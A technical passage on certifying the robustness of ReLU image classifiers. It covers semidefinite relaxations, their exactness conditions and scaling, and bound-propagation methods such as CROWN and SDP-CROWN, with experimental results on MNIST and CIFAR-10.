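The SDP's optimum is at least as large as the quadratic program's for any multipliers that make the quadratic program's objective convex. For any random input and neuron values that the SDP allows, every product $z(z - x)$ has mean zero, so the penalty does too, and the mean squared distance equals the mean of the quadratic program's objective. Because that objective is convex, its mean is at least its value at the mean input and neuron values, by Jensen's inequality. These mean values satisfy all the linear constraints of the quadratic program, so the objective there is at least the program's optimum.

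The argument holds for every choice of multipliers that keeps the objective convex, including a separate multiplier for each neuron. It also holds if both programs contain the same triangle constraints, since these are linear.

The variables of the SDP's dual are the multipliers, with a separate one for each neuron's equality, and its positive semidefinite condition ensures that the Lagrangian is convex. Solving the SDP therefore finds the multipliers that give the best bound for the given input and rival class. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) proved in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* that, for the fixed-radius problem, the SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues has the same value as the best Lagrangian bound of this kind. The shared multipliers that Kuvshinov and Günnemann use take less computation to find but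 generally give weaker bounds.

Separate multipliers matter most when the neurons in a layer have very different weights. In the previous section, adding an irrelevant neuron with a weight of 10 reduced QPRel's certificate from 2 to 0.28. The SDP still gives 2, the exact distance, because it can set the irrelevant neuron's multiplier to zero.

When each layer has a single neuron, the SDP has no such advantage. For two ReLUs in a row and $a = 1$, it gives the same 1.83 as the best convex quadratic program. Without pre-activation bounds, its certificate also has the same upper limit of 2 for inputs farther away.

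### Comparison with the triangle relaxation

For a single ReLU, the triangle is already the tightest convex set, so the SDP cannot improve on it. The SDP's advantage appears when several neurons depend on the same inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with two ReLUs, one applied to $x_1 + x_2$ and the other to $x_1 - x_2$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie between $-1$ and 1, the outputs $z_1$ and $z_2$ add up to at most 2.

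The triangle relaxation treats the neurons separately. Each neuron's input lies between $-2$ and 2, so its output can be at most half its input plus 1. The sum of the outputs can then be as large as $x_1 + 2$, which reaches 3.

The SDP can overestimate a neuron's output only if the neuron's input has variance, and the two neurons share a limited amount of it. The mean squares of $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ add up to twice the sum of the mean squares of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so their total is at most 4. By the formula for the largest mean output, the sum of the outputs is then at most $1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.41$. If the margin is $2.5 - z_1 - z_2$, the SDP proves that the decision cannot change, while the triangle relaxation does not.

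The gap between the triangle bound and the SDP bound can grow with the size of the network. Raghunathan and colleagues compared the two as upper bounds on the sum of all outputs of one hidden layer with $d$ inputs between $-1$ and $1$, $k$ neurons and random weights of $+1$ or $-1$. The triangle bound is always at least $\tfrac12 kd$, while the SDP bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times $k\sqrt{d} + d\sqrt{k}$.

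They also tested three trained MNIST networks, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. The table shows the share of 1,000 test images that each method failed to prove robust. The attack column gives the share that an attack caused the network to misclassify, and no valid method can have a lower failure rate than this.

| Training method | Attack | SDP | Triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the network's slope | 15% | 20% | 97% |
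| Triangle relaxation | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| Adversarial examples | 9% | 18% | 100% |

The triangle relaxation did well only on the network trained for it, and the SDP was slightly better even there. Many of the remaining images, which have no SDP proof, may be vulnerable, since their margin after the attack averaged 1.2, compared with 4.5 for images with a proof.

These results depend on pre-activation bounds. If a variable $x$ lies between $\ell$ and $u$, its square is at most $(\ell + u)x - \ell u$. This constraint limits the variance of $x$ to $(u - m)(m - \ell)$, where $m$ is its mean. When Raghunathan and colleagues left out these constraints for the hidden layers, they could not prove robustness for more than 90% of images.

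### The cost of a full matrix

For a network with $n$ inputs and hidden neurons in total, $G$ has $(n + 1)^2$ entries. An MNIST classifier has 784 inputs, so with just 200 ReLUs, $G$ has about a million entries. Chiu and Zhang describe this as close to the limit of the best general-purpose solvers.

The standard solvers use interior-point methods, which solve a sequence of large linear systems to reach the optimum. Dathathri and colleagues report that, for a network with $n$ neurons, these methods take time on the order of $n^6$ and memory on the order of $n^4$. Doubling the number of neurons can multiply the time by 64 and the memory by 16. They estimate that a network with 10,000 neurons would require about 10 petabytes of memory.

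Running times are long even for small networks. Raghunathan and colleagues needed about 25 minutes per image on four processor cores, compared with five minutes for the linear program with triangles. In Zhang's experiments, a commercial solver took 5 to 20 minutes for each problem on a network with 49 inputs and 150 hidden neurons.

### Solving the program with a low-rank factor

Chiu and Zhang avoid the full matrix by writing it as $G = UU^\top$, where $U$ has $n + 1$ rows but only $r$ columns. Any matrix of this form is positive semidefinite, so that condition no longer needs enforcing. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons on MNIST and $r = 10$, this means optimising about 10,000 numbers instead of about 485,000 distinct matrix entries.

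In the random-variable interpretation, the first column of $U$ holds the means and the other columns describe the variation. With $r = 1$ there is no variation, so the problem is the original one. With $r = n + 1$ the factorisation adds no restriction on $G$, so the problem is the full SDP. Adding a column never raises the optimal value.

The factorised problem is not convex, because its constraints contain products of entries of $U$. A solver may therefore stop in a poor local minimum, whose value cannot be used as a proof. Zhang's earlier method, which used two columns, had the same difficulty. It took 15 to 60 minutes per problem on a convolutional network and guaranteed a global optimum only if the second column's entries for the input were zero.

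Chiu and Zhang get a valid bound from the multipliers, which the solver returns along with $U$. For the fixed-radius problem, the Lagrangian has the form

$$c + g^\top S g,$$

where the number $c$ and the symmetric matrix $S$ depend on the multipliers, the weights, the input $\hat{x}$ and the radius. If the multipliers of the inequality constraints are nonnegative, the Lagrangian is at most the margin for every input within the radius, with $g$ holding the values that the network computes from that input.

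Let $\lambda_{\min}(S)$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $S$. Then $g^\top S g$ is at least $\lambda_{\min}(S)\,\|g\|^2$. Since the input stays within the radius, the neuron values are limited too, so there is a number $R$ with $\|g\| \le R$ in every case. This gives

$$p_j(\rho) \;\ge\; c + R^2 \min\{0, \lambda_{\min}(S)\},$$

where $p_j(\rho)$ is the smallest margin against class $j$ within radius $\rho$.

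This derivation does not assume that the multipliers are optimal. If a solver stops early or in the wrong local minimum, its multipliers still give a valid, though possibly weak, lower bound once any negative inequality multipliers are set to zero.

Because $R^2$ is large, the smallest eigenvalue has to be very close to zero for the bound to prove robustness. For example, if $c = 0.8$ and $R^2 = 2{,}000$, an eigenvalue of $-0.0001$ lowers the bound to 0.6, which still proves robustness against class $j$. An eigenvalue of $-0.001$ lowers it to $-1.2$, which is inconclusive.

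In that case, Chiu and Zhang add a column to $U$, take a small step in the direction given by the negative eigenvalue's eigenvector, and restart the solver. They prove that this step lowers the objective if the solver has converged and no relaxed neuron sits exactly at the corner of the ReLU. In their experiments, ten columns were enough to reduce the remaining gap to about $10^{-8}$. A general guarantee can require on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ columns, which would remove much of the saving.

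The certified bound cannot exceed the value of the full SDP, because the problems for all values of $r$ have the same dual. The factorisation therefore saves time and memory but does not make the certificate tighter.

### Results on MNIST networks

Chiu and Zhang tested three networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. On the network trained on adversarial examples, at a Euclidean radius of 1.0, their method proved 76.2% of 1,000 images robust. An attack succeeded on 22.6%, which left 1.2% undecided. The best linear program with triangles proved 20.9%. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which starts from linear bounds and splits undecided neurons into their two cases, proved 67.2% with a time limit of 300 seconds.

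The next table gives the number of images proved robust out of 1,000, with the mean time per image in brackets. The "SDP" columns give results for the low-rank method.

| Training and radius | Limit from attack | SDP with pre-activation bounds | SDP without them | α,β-CROWN | Triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 1.0 | 774 | 762 (47 s) | 757 (28 s) | 672 (24 s) | 209 (8 s) |
| Adversarial, 1.5 | 471 | 411 (56 s) | 392 (20 s) | 248 (138 s) | 11 (11 s) |
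| Triangle relaxation, 1.0 | 755 | 730 (218 s) | 708 (29 s) | 641 (10 s) | 411 (16 s) |
| Triangle relaxation, 1.5 | 505 | 391 (98 s) | 350 (23 s) | 316 (64 s) | 23 (20 s) |
| Standard, 0.3 | 916 | 911 (128 s) | 866 (21 s) | 797 (23 s) | 728 (8 s) |
| Standard, 0.7 | 485 | 381 (156 s) | 187 (30 s) | 124 (253 s) | 37 (19 s) |

These times come from a laptop. The SDP proofs cover only valid images, because the program also requires every pixel to lie between 0 and 1.

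The gap between the relaxation and the attack widens with the radius, from 5 images at 0.3 to 104 at 0.7 on the network with standard training. Some of those images may have adversarial examples that the attack missed, so the gap is an upper limit on the number of robust images the relaxation fails to certify.

Pre-activation bounds made little difference on the adversarially trained network at radius 1.0, but they doubled the number of proofs on the standard network at radius 0.7. They matter more in deeper networks. Chiu and Zhang compared the average lower bounds on the margin for adversarially trained networks with four, six and nine hidden layers of 100 neurons. Without pre-activation bounds, the SDP became loose at six layers and was worse than the triangles at nine. When it used the same pre-activation bounds as the triangles, it was clearly tighter than they were at every depth.

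The semidefinite relaxation's advantage over α,β-CROWN is largely specific to Euclidean distance. When Chiu and Zhang instead limited the largest change to any pixel to 0.1, both methods proved 791 images robust on the adversarially trained network, but α,β-CROWN took 2 seconds per image and the semidefinite relaxation took 87. At a limit of 0.13, α,β-CROWN proved 673 images robust and the semidefinite relaxation proved 632.

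### Larger networks

Dathathri and colleagues had already used the smallest eigenvalue to obtain valid bounds at every step of a different solver. Their solver works only with the multipliers and never stores the matrix, and its memory use grows in proportion to the number of neurons. It finds the eigenvector for each step by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector, and each multiplication takes about as much computation as running the network forwards and backwards. On a large convolutional network, the solver estimates the eigenvalue in about 0.2 seconds per step, but the final certificate uses an exact calculation that takes about five minutes.

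This made it possible to apply the SDP to convolutional networks with 10,000 to 20,000 neurons, with perturbations measured by the largest change to any pixel. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with about 10,000 neurons, the SDP raised verified accuracy for perturbations up to 0.1 from 0.4% with the triangle relaxation to 87.8%, close to the upper limit of 95.2% found by an attack. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it raised verified accuracy from 5.8% to 39.6% for a network of similar size, where the limit was 53.0%. A network with about 20,000 neurons reached 32.8%, with a limit of 64.0%.

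The solver took up to three hours on one graphics processor for each convolutional problem. In preliminary tests, Dathathri and colleagues found that the gap between the method's results and the attack's grew with network size, so lower memory use alone does not make the method suitable for large networks. In *SDP-CROWN* (2025), Chiu and colleagues still judged SDP methods impractical for realistic networks because the running time grows with the cube of the number of neurons. They instead built a less computationally demanding SDP-based bound into bound propagation.

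## When is the semidefinite relaxation of a ReLU network exact?

The semidefinite relaxation gives the true distance when its solution is a rank-one matrix, because such a matrix contains an actual input and the neuron values the network computes from it. In 2020 Zhang used a geometric argument to determine when this happens. A single neuron has a simple test. For one layer, the relaxation is exact under restrictive conditions, and for two or more layers it is usually loose.

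### Why a zero gap is not enough

Zhang counts the relaxation as exact only if it has a single solution and that solution has rank one, which is stricter than requiring a relaxation gap of zero. Suppose the input is $\hat{x} = 0$ and the decision changes when $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x) \ge 1$, that is, when $|x| \ge 1$. The nearest adversarial inputs are $1$ and $-1$, and the relaxation gives the correct distance of 1. But any average of the two rank-one solutions is also optimal. Interior-point solvers converge to a solution of the highest possible rank, so they return a mixture whose mean input is 0, the original input. The solver therefore certifies the correct distance without finding an adversarial example. When the rank-one solution is unique, the solver returns both the correct distance and an adversarial example.

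### Replacing the boundary with a ball

In the minimal-distance problem, the values $z$ of the last hidden layer must satisfy $w^\top z + b \le 0$, where the left side is the margin. These values fill a half-space. Zhang replaces the half-space with a ball of radius $\rho$ around a target $\hat{z}$:

$$\min_x \; \|x - \hat{x}\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|f(x) - \hat{z}\| \le \rho,$$

where $f(x)$ now stands for the last hidden layer's values. With the target

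$$\hat{z} = -w\left(\frac{b}{\|w\|^2} + \frac{\rho}{\|w\|}\right),$$

the ball lies inside the half-space and touches its edge at one point. As $\rho$ grows, the ball fills the half-space, so the original problem is the limit of the ball problem.

For finite $\rho$, the ball leaves out some outputs that change the decision, so the true optimum of the ball problem can be larger than the distance to the rival class. A lower bound on that optimum is therefore not a certificate for the original problem. If the relaxation is exact, its solution gives an adversarial example, and the length of the perturbation is an upper bound on the distance.

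In the one-neuron example, the decision changes when the output reaches 1, so the target is $\hat{z} = 1 + \rho$ and the ball is the interval from 1 to $1 + 2\rho$.

### From a spherical cap to a hyperbola

In the vector picture from the previous section, a vector's height is a mean and its horizontal length is a standard deviation. For one neuron, the vectors are the vertical unit vector $e$, the input vector $\mathbf{x}$ and the output vector $\mathbf{z}$. The matrix has rank one exactly when $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{z}$ are both vertical.

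For a given $\mathbf{x}$, the ReLU constraints become

$$\langle \mathbf{z}, e \rangle \ge \max(0, \langle \mathbf{x}, e \rangle), \qquad \|\mathbf{z}\|^2 \le \langle \mathbf{z}, \mathbf{x} \rangle.$$

The inequality on the right keeps $\mathbf{z}$ inside the previous section's sphere, centred at $\mathbf{x}/2$. The one on the left cuts off everything below a horizontal plane, leaving a spherical cap.

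The output must also come within $\rho$ of the target, which is the point $\hat{z}e$ on the vertical axis. If the target lies above the cap, the nearest point of the cap is at distance $\|\hat{z}e - \mathbf{x}/2\| - \|\mathbf{x}/2\|$, the distance to the ball's centre minus its radius. Requiring this to be at most $\rho$ and multiplying by two gives

$$\|\mathbf{x} - 2\hat{z}e\| - \|\mathbf{x}\| \le 2\rho.$$

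Points whose distances to the origin and $2\hat{z}e$ differ by a constant form a hyperbola. Solving the relaxation therefore means finding the point closest to $\hat{x}e$ that this hyperbola does not cut off.

If $\hat{z} > \rho$, the target excludes an output of zero. The lower branch of the hyperbola forms an arch over the origin, with its top at height $\hat{z} - \rho$, the smallest output allowed. The points under the arch are forbidden. If $\hat{x}$ is below $\hat{z} - \rho$, the true solution is the top of the arch. All other points on the arch have a nonzero horizontal component, so they correspond to inputs with nonzero variance.

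The point $\hat{x}e$ lies on the arch's vertical axis. The top of the arch is the nearest point to it if the distance between them is less than the arch's radius of curvature at the top, which is $(\hat{z}^2 - \rho^2)/\rho$. If $\hat{x}e$ is farther below, the sides are nearer and the relaxation is loose. The relaxation is therefore exact if $\hat{z} - \hat{x} < \hat{z}^2/\rho$. Zhang proves this with the S-lemma, which applies because the squared distance and the hyperbola are each given by one quadratic.

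### The one-neuron theorem

Zhang's theorem for a single neuron combines this case with the one in which the hyperbola disappears. The relaxation is exact if and only if

$$\rho \ge |\hat{z}| \qquad \text{or} \qquad \rho < \frac{\hat{z}}{1 - \min\{0, \hat{x}/\hat{z}\}}.$$

If $\rho \ge |\hat{z}|$, the relaxation is exact because an output of zero is allowed. If $\hat{x} \ge 0$ and the target $\hat{z}$ is positive, it is exact at every radius. A gap can occur only when $\hat{x} < 0$, so that the input leaves the neuron off, and only for a middle range of radii. For example, with $\hat{z} = 1$ and $\hat{x} = -3$, the relaxation is loose for $\rho$ between 0.25 and 1.

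In the one-neuron example, $\hat{z} = 1 + \rho$ and $\hat{x} = -a$. Substituting these values and simplifying gives

$$a < 1 + \frac{1}{\rho}.$$

As $\rho$ grows, the right side falls to 1. This agrees with the quadratic program, whose bound is exact for $a \le 1$ and equals $2\sqrt{a}$ for $a > 1$. The next table shows this change for $a = 3$, where the true distance is 4 at every radius.

| Ball radius $\rho$ | Exact for $a$ below | Relaxed distance at $a = 3$ |
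|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.97 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 3.61 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 3.48 |
| Limit | 1 | 3.46 |

Small balls are easier because they also limit how far the relaxed output can vary. In the limit, the arch becomes a parabola with radius of curvature 2 at the top, so the relaxation is exact only if the true distance, $1 + a$, is at most 2.

### One hidden layer

With a whole layer, $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(Wx)$, every neuron has its own hyperbola, and the relaxation looks for the nearest point allowed by all of them. The S-lemma no longer gives an exact answer for several quadratics, so Zhang's theorem for this case gives sufficient conditions but not necessary ones. The relaxation is exact if the original input already lands in the ball, or if

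$$\rho < \frac{\hat{z}_{\min}}{2(1 + \kappa)} \quad \text{and} \quad \|W\hat{x} - \hat{z}\|_\infty < \frac{\hat{z}_{\min}^2}{2\rho\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \|W\|^2\, \|(WW^\top)^{-1}\|_\infty.$$

Here $\hat{z}_{\min}$ is the smallest entry of the target. The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry of a vector, or the largest sum of absolute values in a row of a matrix.

The inequality on $\rho$ requires every neuron's target to be positive and large compared with the ball's radius. The other inequality limits how far the neurons' original inputs may be from their targets. $\kappa$ measures how much the neurons overlap, and it is 1 if the rows of $W$ are perpendicular and equally long and grows as they become closer to parallel. With the target $(1, 1)$ and weight rows $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the theorem covers radii up to 0.25. If the rows are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, then $\kappa$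 is about 7.9 and the limit falls to 0.056. At a radius of 0.05, each neuron's input may differ from its target by up to 10 with the first pair of rows, but only by 1.27 with the second.

These conditions are narrow in three ways.

- **Active neurons.** Because the radius is smaller than every target value, all neurons are switched on throughout the ball. There the network is linear, so the original problem is already convex. The theorem shows that the semidefinite program solves it correctly without fixing the neurons' states in advance.
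- **Number of neurons.** The inverse of $WW^\top$ exists only if the rows of $W$ are linearly independent, so the layer cannot have more neurons than inputs.
- **The limit.** Since $\kappa$ is at least 1, the radius must be below a quarter of the smallest target value. In the limit that recovers the original problem, no target value grows faster than $\rho$, so a large enough ball always breaks this condition. Nor can a correctly classified input already lie in the ball. The theorem therefore never establishes exactness for the minimal-distance problem itself.

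### Exactness at a fixed radius

Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, applied Zhang's argument to the fixed-radius problem. For one neuron with input $x + b$, they proved that the relaxation is exact if $\hat{x} \ge -b$, meaning that the neuron's input is nonnegative at the original point $\hat{x}$.

The one-neuron example shows what happens otherwise. Within a perturbation radius $r$ of $\hat{x} = -a$, the largest true output is $\max(0, r - a)$. For $r \le 2a$, the largest relaxed output is

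$$\frac{r^2}{4a},$$

and for larger radii the relaxation is exact. At $a = 9$ and $r = 6$, the relaxed neuron can return 1 although the real one always returns 0.

This example also contradicts a broader theorem in the same paper that the relaxation is always exact for one layer when the inputs fill a Euclidean ball. The proof treats coefficients that depend on the neurons' output vectors as if they were constant.

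Chiu and colleagues proved a narrower result, that the relaxation used in SDP-CROWN is exact for a layer in which each ReLU has its own input, provided the ball of inputs is centred at zero. In the one-neuron example this corresponds to $a = 0$.

A larger relaxation can be exact for more networks. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026) studies a program whose matrices also contain products of up to four variables. Its exactness result still requires strict conditions on the network. The network has one hidden layer, each input has its own lower and upper limits, and each neuron that could switch on or off shares inputs with at most one other such neuron. The shared inputs must act on both neurons through a single weighted sum, and each neuron's unshared inputs must be able to switch it on or off whatever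 the shared inputs are. A fully connected image classifier does not qualify, because every neuron receives every pixel.

### Why a second layer breaks exactness

Zhang's example for several layers is $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x))$, which has the same output as a single ReLU. This chain also weakened the quadratic program. With one ReLU, the vector $\mathbf{z}$ has to lie in the target ball, but with two, $\mathbf{z}$ is the input to the second ReLU, so it only has to lie beyond the hyperbola.

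To see why this matters, let $\hat{x} = -a$ and let $\theta$ be the angle between $\mathbf{z}$ and the vertical. For a given $\mathbf{z}$, the nearest suitable $\mathbf{x}$ lies at a distance of

$$\|\mathbf{z}\| + a\cos\theta$$

from $\hat{x}e$. The true solution has $\theta = 0$. Tilting $\mathbf{z}$ reduces the second term but requires a longer $\mathbf{z}$, so the relaxation is exact only if the extra length always outweighs the saving.

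In the limit of large $\rho$, the decision changes at an output of 1. With one ReLU, $\mathbf{z}$ must reach a height of 1, so its length is $1/\cos\theta$, or about $1 + \theta^2/2$ for small angles. With two ReLUs, $\mathbf{z}$ must reach the parabola, so its length is $2/(1 + \cos\theta)$, or about $1 + \theta^2/4$. The saving from tilting is about $a\theta^2/2$ in both cases, so it exceeds the added length when $a > 1$ with one ReLU and when $a > \tfrac12$ with two. The best angle for two ReLUs gives a certificate of $2\sqrt{2a} - a$ for $a$ between $\tfrac12$ and 2, and 2 for all larger $a$.

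The same calculation works for $k$ ReLUs in a row. Each relaxed ReLU can turn its input vector by an angle $\delta$ if it shortens the vector by a factor of $\cos\delta$. Many small turns shorten the vector less than one large turn through the same total angle, so dividing $\theta$ equally among the ReLUs gives a required length of $1/\cos^k(\theta/k)$. The relaxation is exact only up to $a = 1/k$.

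| ReLUs in a row | Exact up to | Certificate at $a = 1$ (true distance 2) | Certificate at $a = 9$ (true distance 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a = 1$ | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | $a = 1/2$ | 1.83 | 2 |
| 3 | $a = 1/3$ | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 10 | $a = 1/10$ | 1.13 | 1.13 |

As layers are added, the certificate falls towards 1, which is the bound from the ReLU's steepest slope alone.

These figures, like Zhang's analysis, leave out pre-activation bounds. Adding the bounds closes the relaxation gap for this chain, as it did for the quadratic program, but it cannot do so for a neuron in a deeper layer whose input really can take either sign.

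For several layers, Zhang's only general guarantee covers the trivial case where the network already maps the original input into the target ball. The relaxation is then exact and returns that input, at distance zero.

### Experiments on trained networks

Zhang tested the predictions on MNIST with three networks. Two were fully connected, with one and three hidden layers of 50 neurons each, and took images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. The third took full-size images and had two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 100 neurons. To study depth, Zhang used only the first layer of a network, then the first two, and so on.

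Each setting had 1,000 instances. The input $\hat{x}$ was an image from outside the training set, and the target $\hat{z}$ was the network's output for a different image, so the target was always attainable. Zhang counted a solution as rank one if its largest eigenvalue was more than 1,000 times the second largest.

For the convolutional network, the success rate was 100% with one layer and 0% with two or more. For the fully connected network, the relaxation was usually exact with one layer, with most failures at intermediate radii. With more layers, it was usually loose until the ball was large enough to contain the original output.

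The theorem does not guarantee the one-layer successes, because $WW^\top$ has no inverse in those networks. The fully connected networks have 50 neurons in the first layer but only 49 inputs, and the first convolutional layer has thousands of neurons for 784 pixels. The 0% figure needs some caution because Zhang solved the convolutional problems with the two-column method, which can miss a rank-one solution that exists. In Zhang's experience, though, the method consistently succeeded when the relaxation was exact. The fully connected results do not have this problem, because Zhang used a standard solver that finds the global optimum.

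Zhang then studied the original problem, using the one-layer fully connected network and balls that touch the decision boundary. The results depended on the radius.

| Ball radius $\rho$ | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.07 | No relaxed solution, so the network cannot produce any output in the ball |
| 0.07 to 0.4 | Relaxed distance equals the distance to the mean input |
| 0.4 to 60 | Relaxed distance is larger than the distance to the mean input |
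| Above 60 | The two distances coincide again |

In the third row, the solution has variance, which adds to the relaxed distance. The mean input then misses the target ball, but it still changed the network's decision in every case, so the relaxation can work as an attack even when it is not exact. However, its value is not a certificate for the original problem, because the ball is still finite.

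### Loose bounds that still certify

A verifier can prove robustness whenever the relaxed margin is positive, even if it isn't exact. At $a = 9$ and a radius of 5, the one-neuron relaxation allows an output of $25/36 \approx 0.69$, while the true output is 0. The relaxed margin is therefore 0.31 instead of 1, which is still enough for a proof. The proof fails from a radius of 6 onwards, although the decision is stable up to 10.

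Chiu and Zhang also argue that because verification is NP-hard, every polynomial-time relaxation must become loose at a large enough radius, but that this doesn't matter if an attack already succeeds there. They compared the average lower bound on the margin with the average margin after an attack, using ten images and all nine other classes for each. On trained networks with two hidden layers, the bounds stayed close to the attack's margin for as long as that margin was positive. Their low-rank method could therefore certify nearly every image that withstood an attack at a radius of 1.0, although the relaxation is usually not exact at that depth.

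*A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) describes the relaxation gap as still significant in most settings, even though the semidefinite relaxation's advantage over linear ones grows with the number of hidden layers. Its method repeatedly adds constraints that approximate the missing non-convex conditions and solves the program again until it produces a certificate. No step makes the gap larger.

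## How are Euclidean bounds computed for larger networks?

Solving a full semidefinite program can take hours per image on a network with 20,000 neurons. Verifiers for larger networks instead bound the margin within a fixed radius $\rho$ by passing simple bounds from layer to layer.

### Multiplying the layers' spectral norms

The simplest method is the rate-of-change bound, with the product of the layers' spectral norms as the limit on the margin's slope. The spectral norm $\|W\|$ is the most that $W$ can stretch a vector. For a network with weight matrices $W^1, \dots, W^N$,

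$$m_j(x) \;\ge\; m_j(\hat{x}) - \rho\, \|c^\top W^N\|\, \|W^{N-1}\| \cdots \|W^1\|,$$

where $c$ has the entry 1 for the current class, $-1$ for class $j$ and 0 elsewhere.

The norms need to be computed only once per network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) points out that the computation has to approach them from above. Power iteration, a common algorithm for computing them, approaches them from below, so stopping it early can make the certificate too large.

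The product is usually too large because it is calculated as if each layer's input pointed in the direction that the layer stretches most. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews more careful estimates, such as LipSDP, which bounds the steepest slope of the network with a semidefinite program. In tests by Chiu and colleagues in 2025, LipSDP raised verified accuracy on one small convolutional network from 77.5% to 78.5%, but took 0.9 hours instead of 0.1 seconds. That network had been trained to have small spectral norms, which left little room for improvement.

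### Bound propagation step by step

Unlike the product of norms, bound propagation takes account of which neurons can switch on or off near $\hat{x}$. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduces a version called CROWN, which has four steps.

1. **Bound the input of each neuron.** Find pre-activation bounds $\ell$ and $u$ on the neuron's input $t$ that hold for every $x$ in the ball.
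2. **Replace each ReLU with two lines.** If $\ell < 0 < u$, the upper line is the top edge of the triangle, $u(t - \ell)/(u - \ell)$, and the lower line is $\alpha t$, for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The other neurons are already linear.
3. **Substitute backwards.** The margin is a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs. Use the lower line for each neuron with a positive coefficient and the upper line for each neuron with a negative one. The result is a linear lower bound in terms of the layer's inputs, which are linear in the outputs of the layer before. Repeating this down to the input gives $m_j(x) \ge g^\top x + h$.
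4. **Minimise over the ball.** The smallest value of a linear function over a ball has a closed form, so the bound is $g^\top \hat{x} + h - \rho\|g\|$.

A small network, adapted from an example by Chiu and colleagues, shows how much the pre-activation bounds in step 1 matter. Its first layer computes $z_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $z_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2)$, and its margin is

$$m(x) = 1.8 - \text{ReLU}(z_1 - z_2) - \text{ReLU}(z_2 - z_1) = 1.8 - |z_1 - z_2|.$$

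Let $\hat{x} = (1, 1)$ and $\rho = 1$. Both inputs stay between 0 and 2, so the ReLUs in the first layer are always on and $z = x$. The smallest margin is $1.8 - \sqrt2 \approx 0.39$.

Combining the limits on $x_1$ and $x_2$ shows that $x_1 - x_2$ lies between $-2$ and 2. The upper line for both ReLUs in the second layer is then $\tfrac12 t + 1$. Substituting it gives

$$m(x) \ge 1.8 - \left(\tfrac12(x_1 - x_2) + 1\right) - \left(\tfrac12(x_2 - x_1) + 1\right) = -0.2,$$

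which proves nothing. But these limits are too wide, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ can't reach opposite extremes within the ball. Applying steps 3 and 4 to $x_1 - x_2$ itself gives limits of $\pm\sqrt2$, since its gradient has length $\sqrt2$. The upper line becomes $\tfrac12 t + \tfrac12\sqrt2$, and the bound is $1.8 - \sqrt2$, the exact answer.

CROWN computes its pre-activation bounds layer by layer, treating each neuron's input as the output of a smaller network. Zhang and colleagues report that computing a bound for a network with over 10,000 neurons takes about a minute on one processor core.

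Every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN chooses the lower slope separately for each neuron, which increased certificates by up to 26%. α-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient ascent for each problem.

Better slopes can improve the bounds only so far. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that no method in a large family that relaxes each ReLU separately can give tighter bounds than the linear program that relaxes each ReLU to a triangle. They then used more than 22 processor-years to solve such programs for perturbations measured by the largest change to any pixel. Their lower bounds were only slightly better than those of a much faster method, and the upper bounds from an attack were still 1.5 to 5 times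 as large.

### Why bound propagation is loose for Euclidean balls

The lines in step 2 must hold over each neuron's whole interval. Together, the intervals form a box, so the lines hold even at its corners, where all neurons reach their limits at once. If the neurons' inputs fill a ball of radius $\rho$ in $n$ dimensions, the corners of the box around it are $\sqrt{n}\,\rho$ from the centre. Step 4 minimises over the ball, but the constant $h$ already includes the looseness from the box.

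Consider minimising

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{100} \text{ReLU}(x_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x\| \le 1.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of 100 coordinates is at most $\sqrt{100}\,\|x\| = 10$, so the minimum is $-10$, reached when every $x_i$ is 0.1.

Any single coordinate can reach 1 or $-1$, so the interval for each neuron is $[-1, 1]$ and the upper line is $\tfrac12 x_i + \tfrac12$. Substituting this line for all 100 neurons gives

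$$-\sum_i \text{ReLU}(x_i) \;\ge\; -\tfrac12 \sum_i x_i - 50.$$

The linear part is at least $-5$ on the ball, so the bound is $-55$. At the true minimiser, each line equals 0.55, while the ReLU equals 0.1.

The spectral-norm bound is exact here because the sum's steepest slope is 10 and its value at the centre is 0. If the centre moves to $x_i = -1$ for every $i$, no neuron can switch on within the ball, so the true minimum is 0. Bound propagation gives this value, but the spectral-norm bound is still $-10$.

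Real networks can resemble either case. Chiu and colleagues tested nine networks trained to have small spectral norms, and the product of norms gave a higher verified accuracy than α-CROWN on all nine. Solving the linear program with triangles did not reliably help. On one CIFAR-10 network, it took 0.3 hours per image and reached 24.5% verified accuracy, the same as α-CROWN, which took 5.8 seconds.

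### SDP-CROWN: one extra parameter per layer

SDP-CROWN keeps the backward substitution but computes the constant $h$ over the ball instead of the box. Its main theorem covers a layer of ReLUs whose inputs lie in a ball of radius $\rho$ around $\hat{x}$. For any coefficients $c$, slopes $g$ and number $\lambda > 0$,

$$c^\top \text{ReLU}(x) \;\ge\; g^\top x - \frac12\left(\lambda\left(\rho^2 - \|\hat{x}\|^2\right) + \frac{\|\phi\|^2}{\lambda}\right),$$

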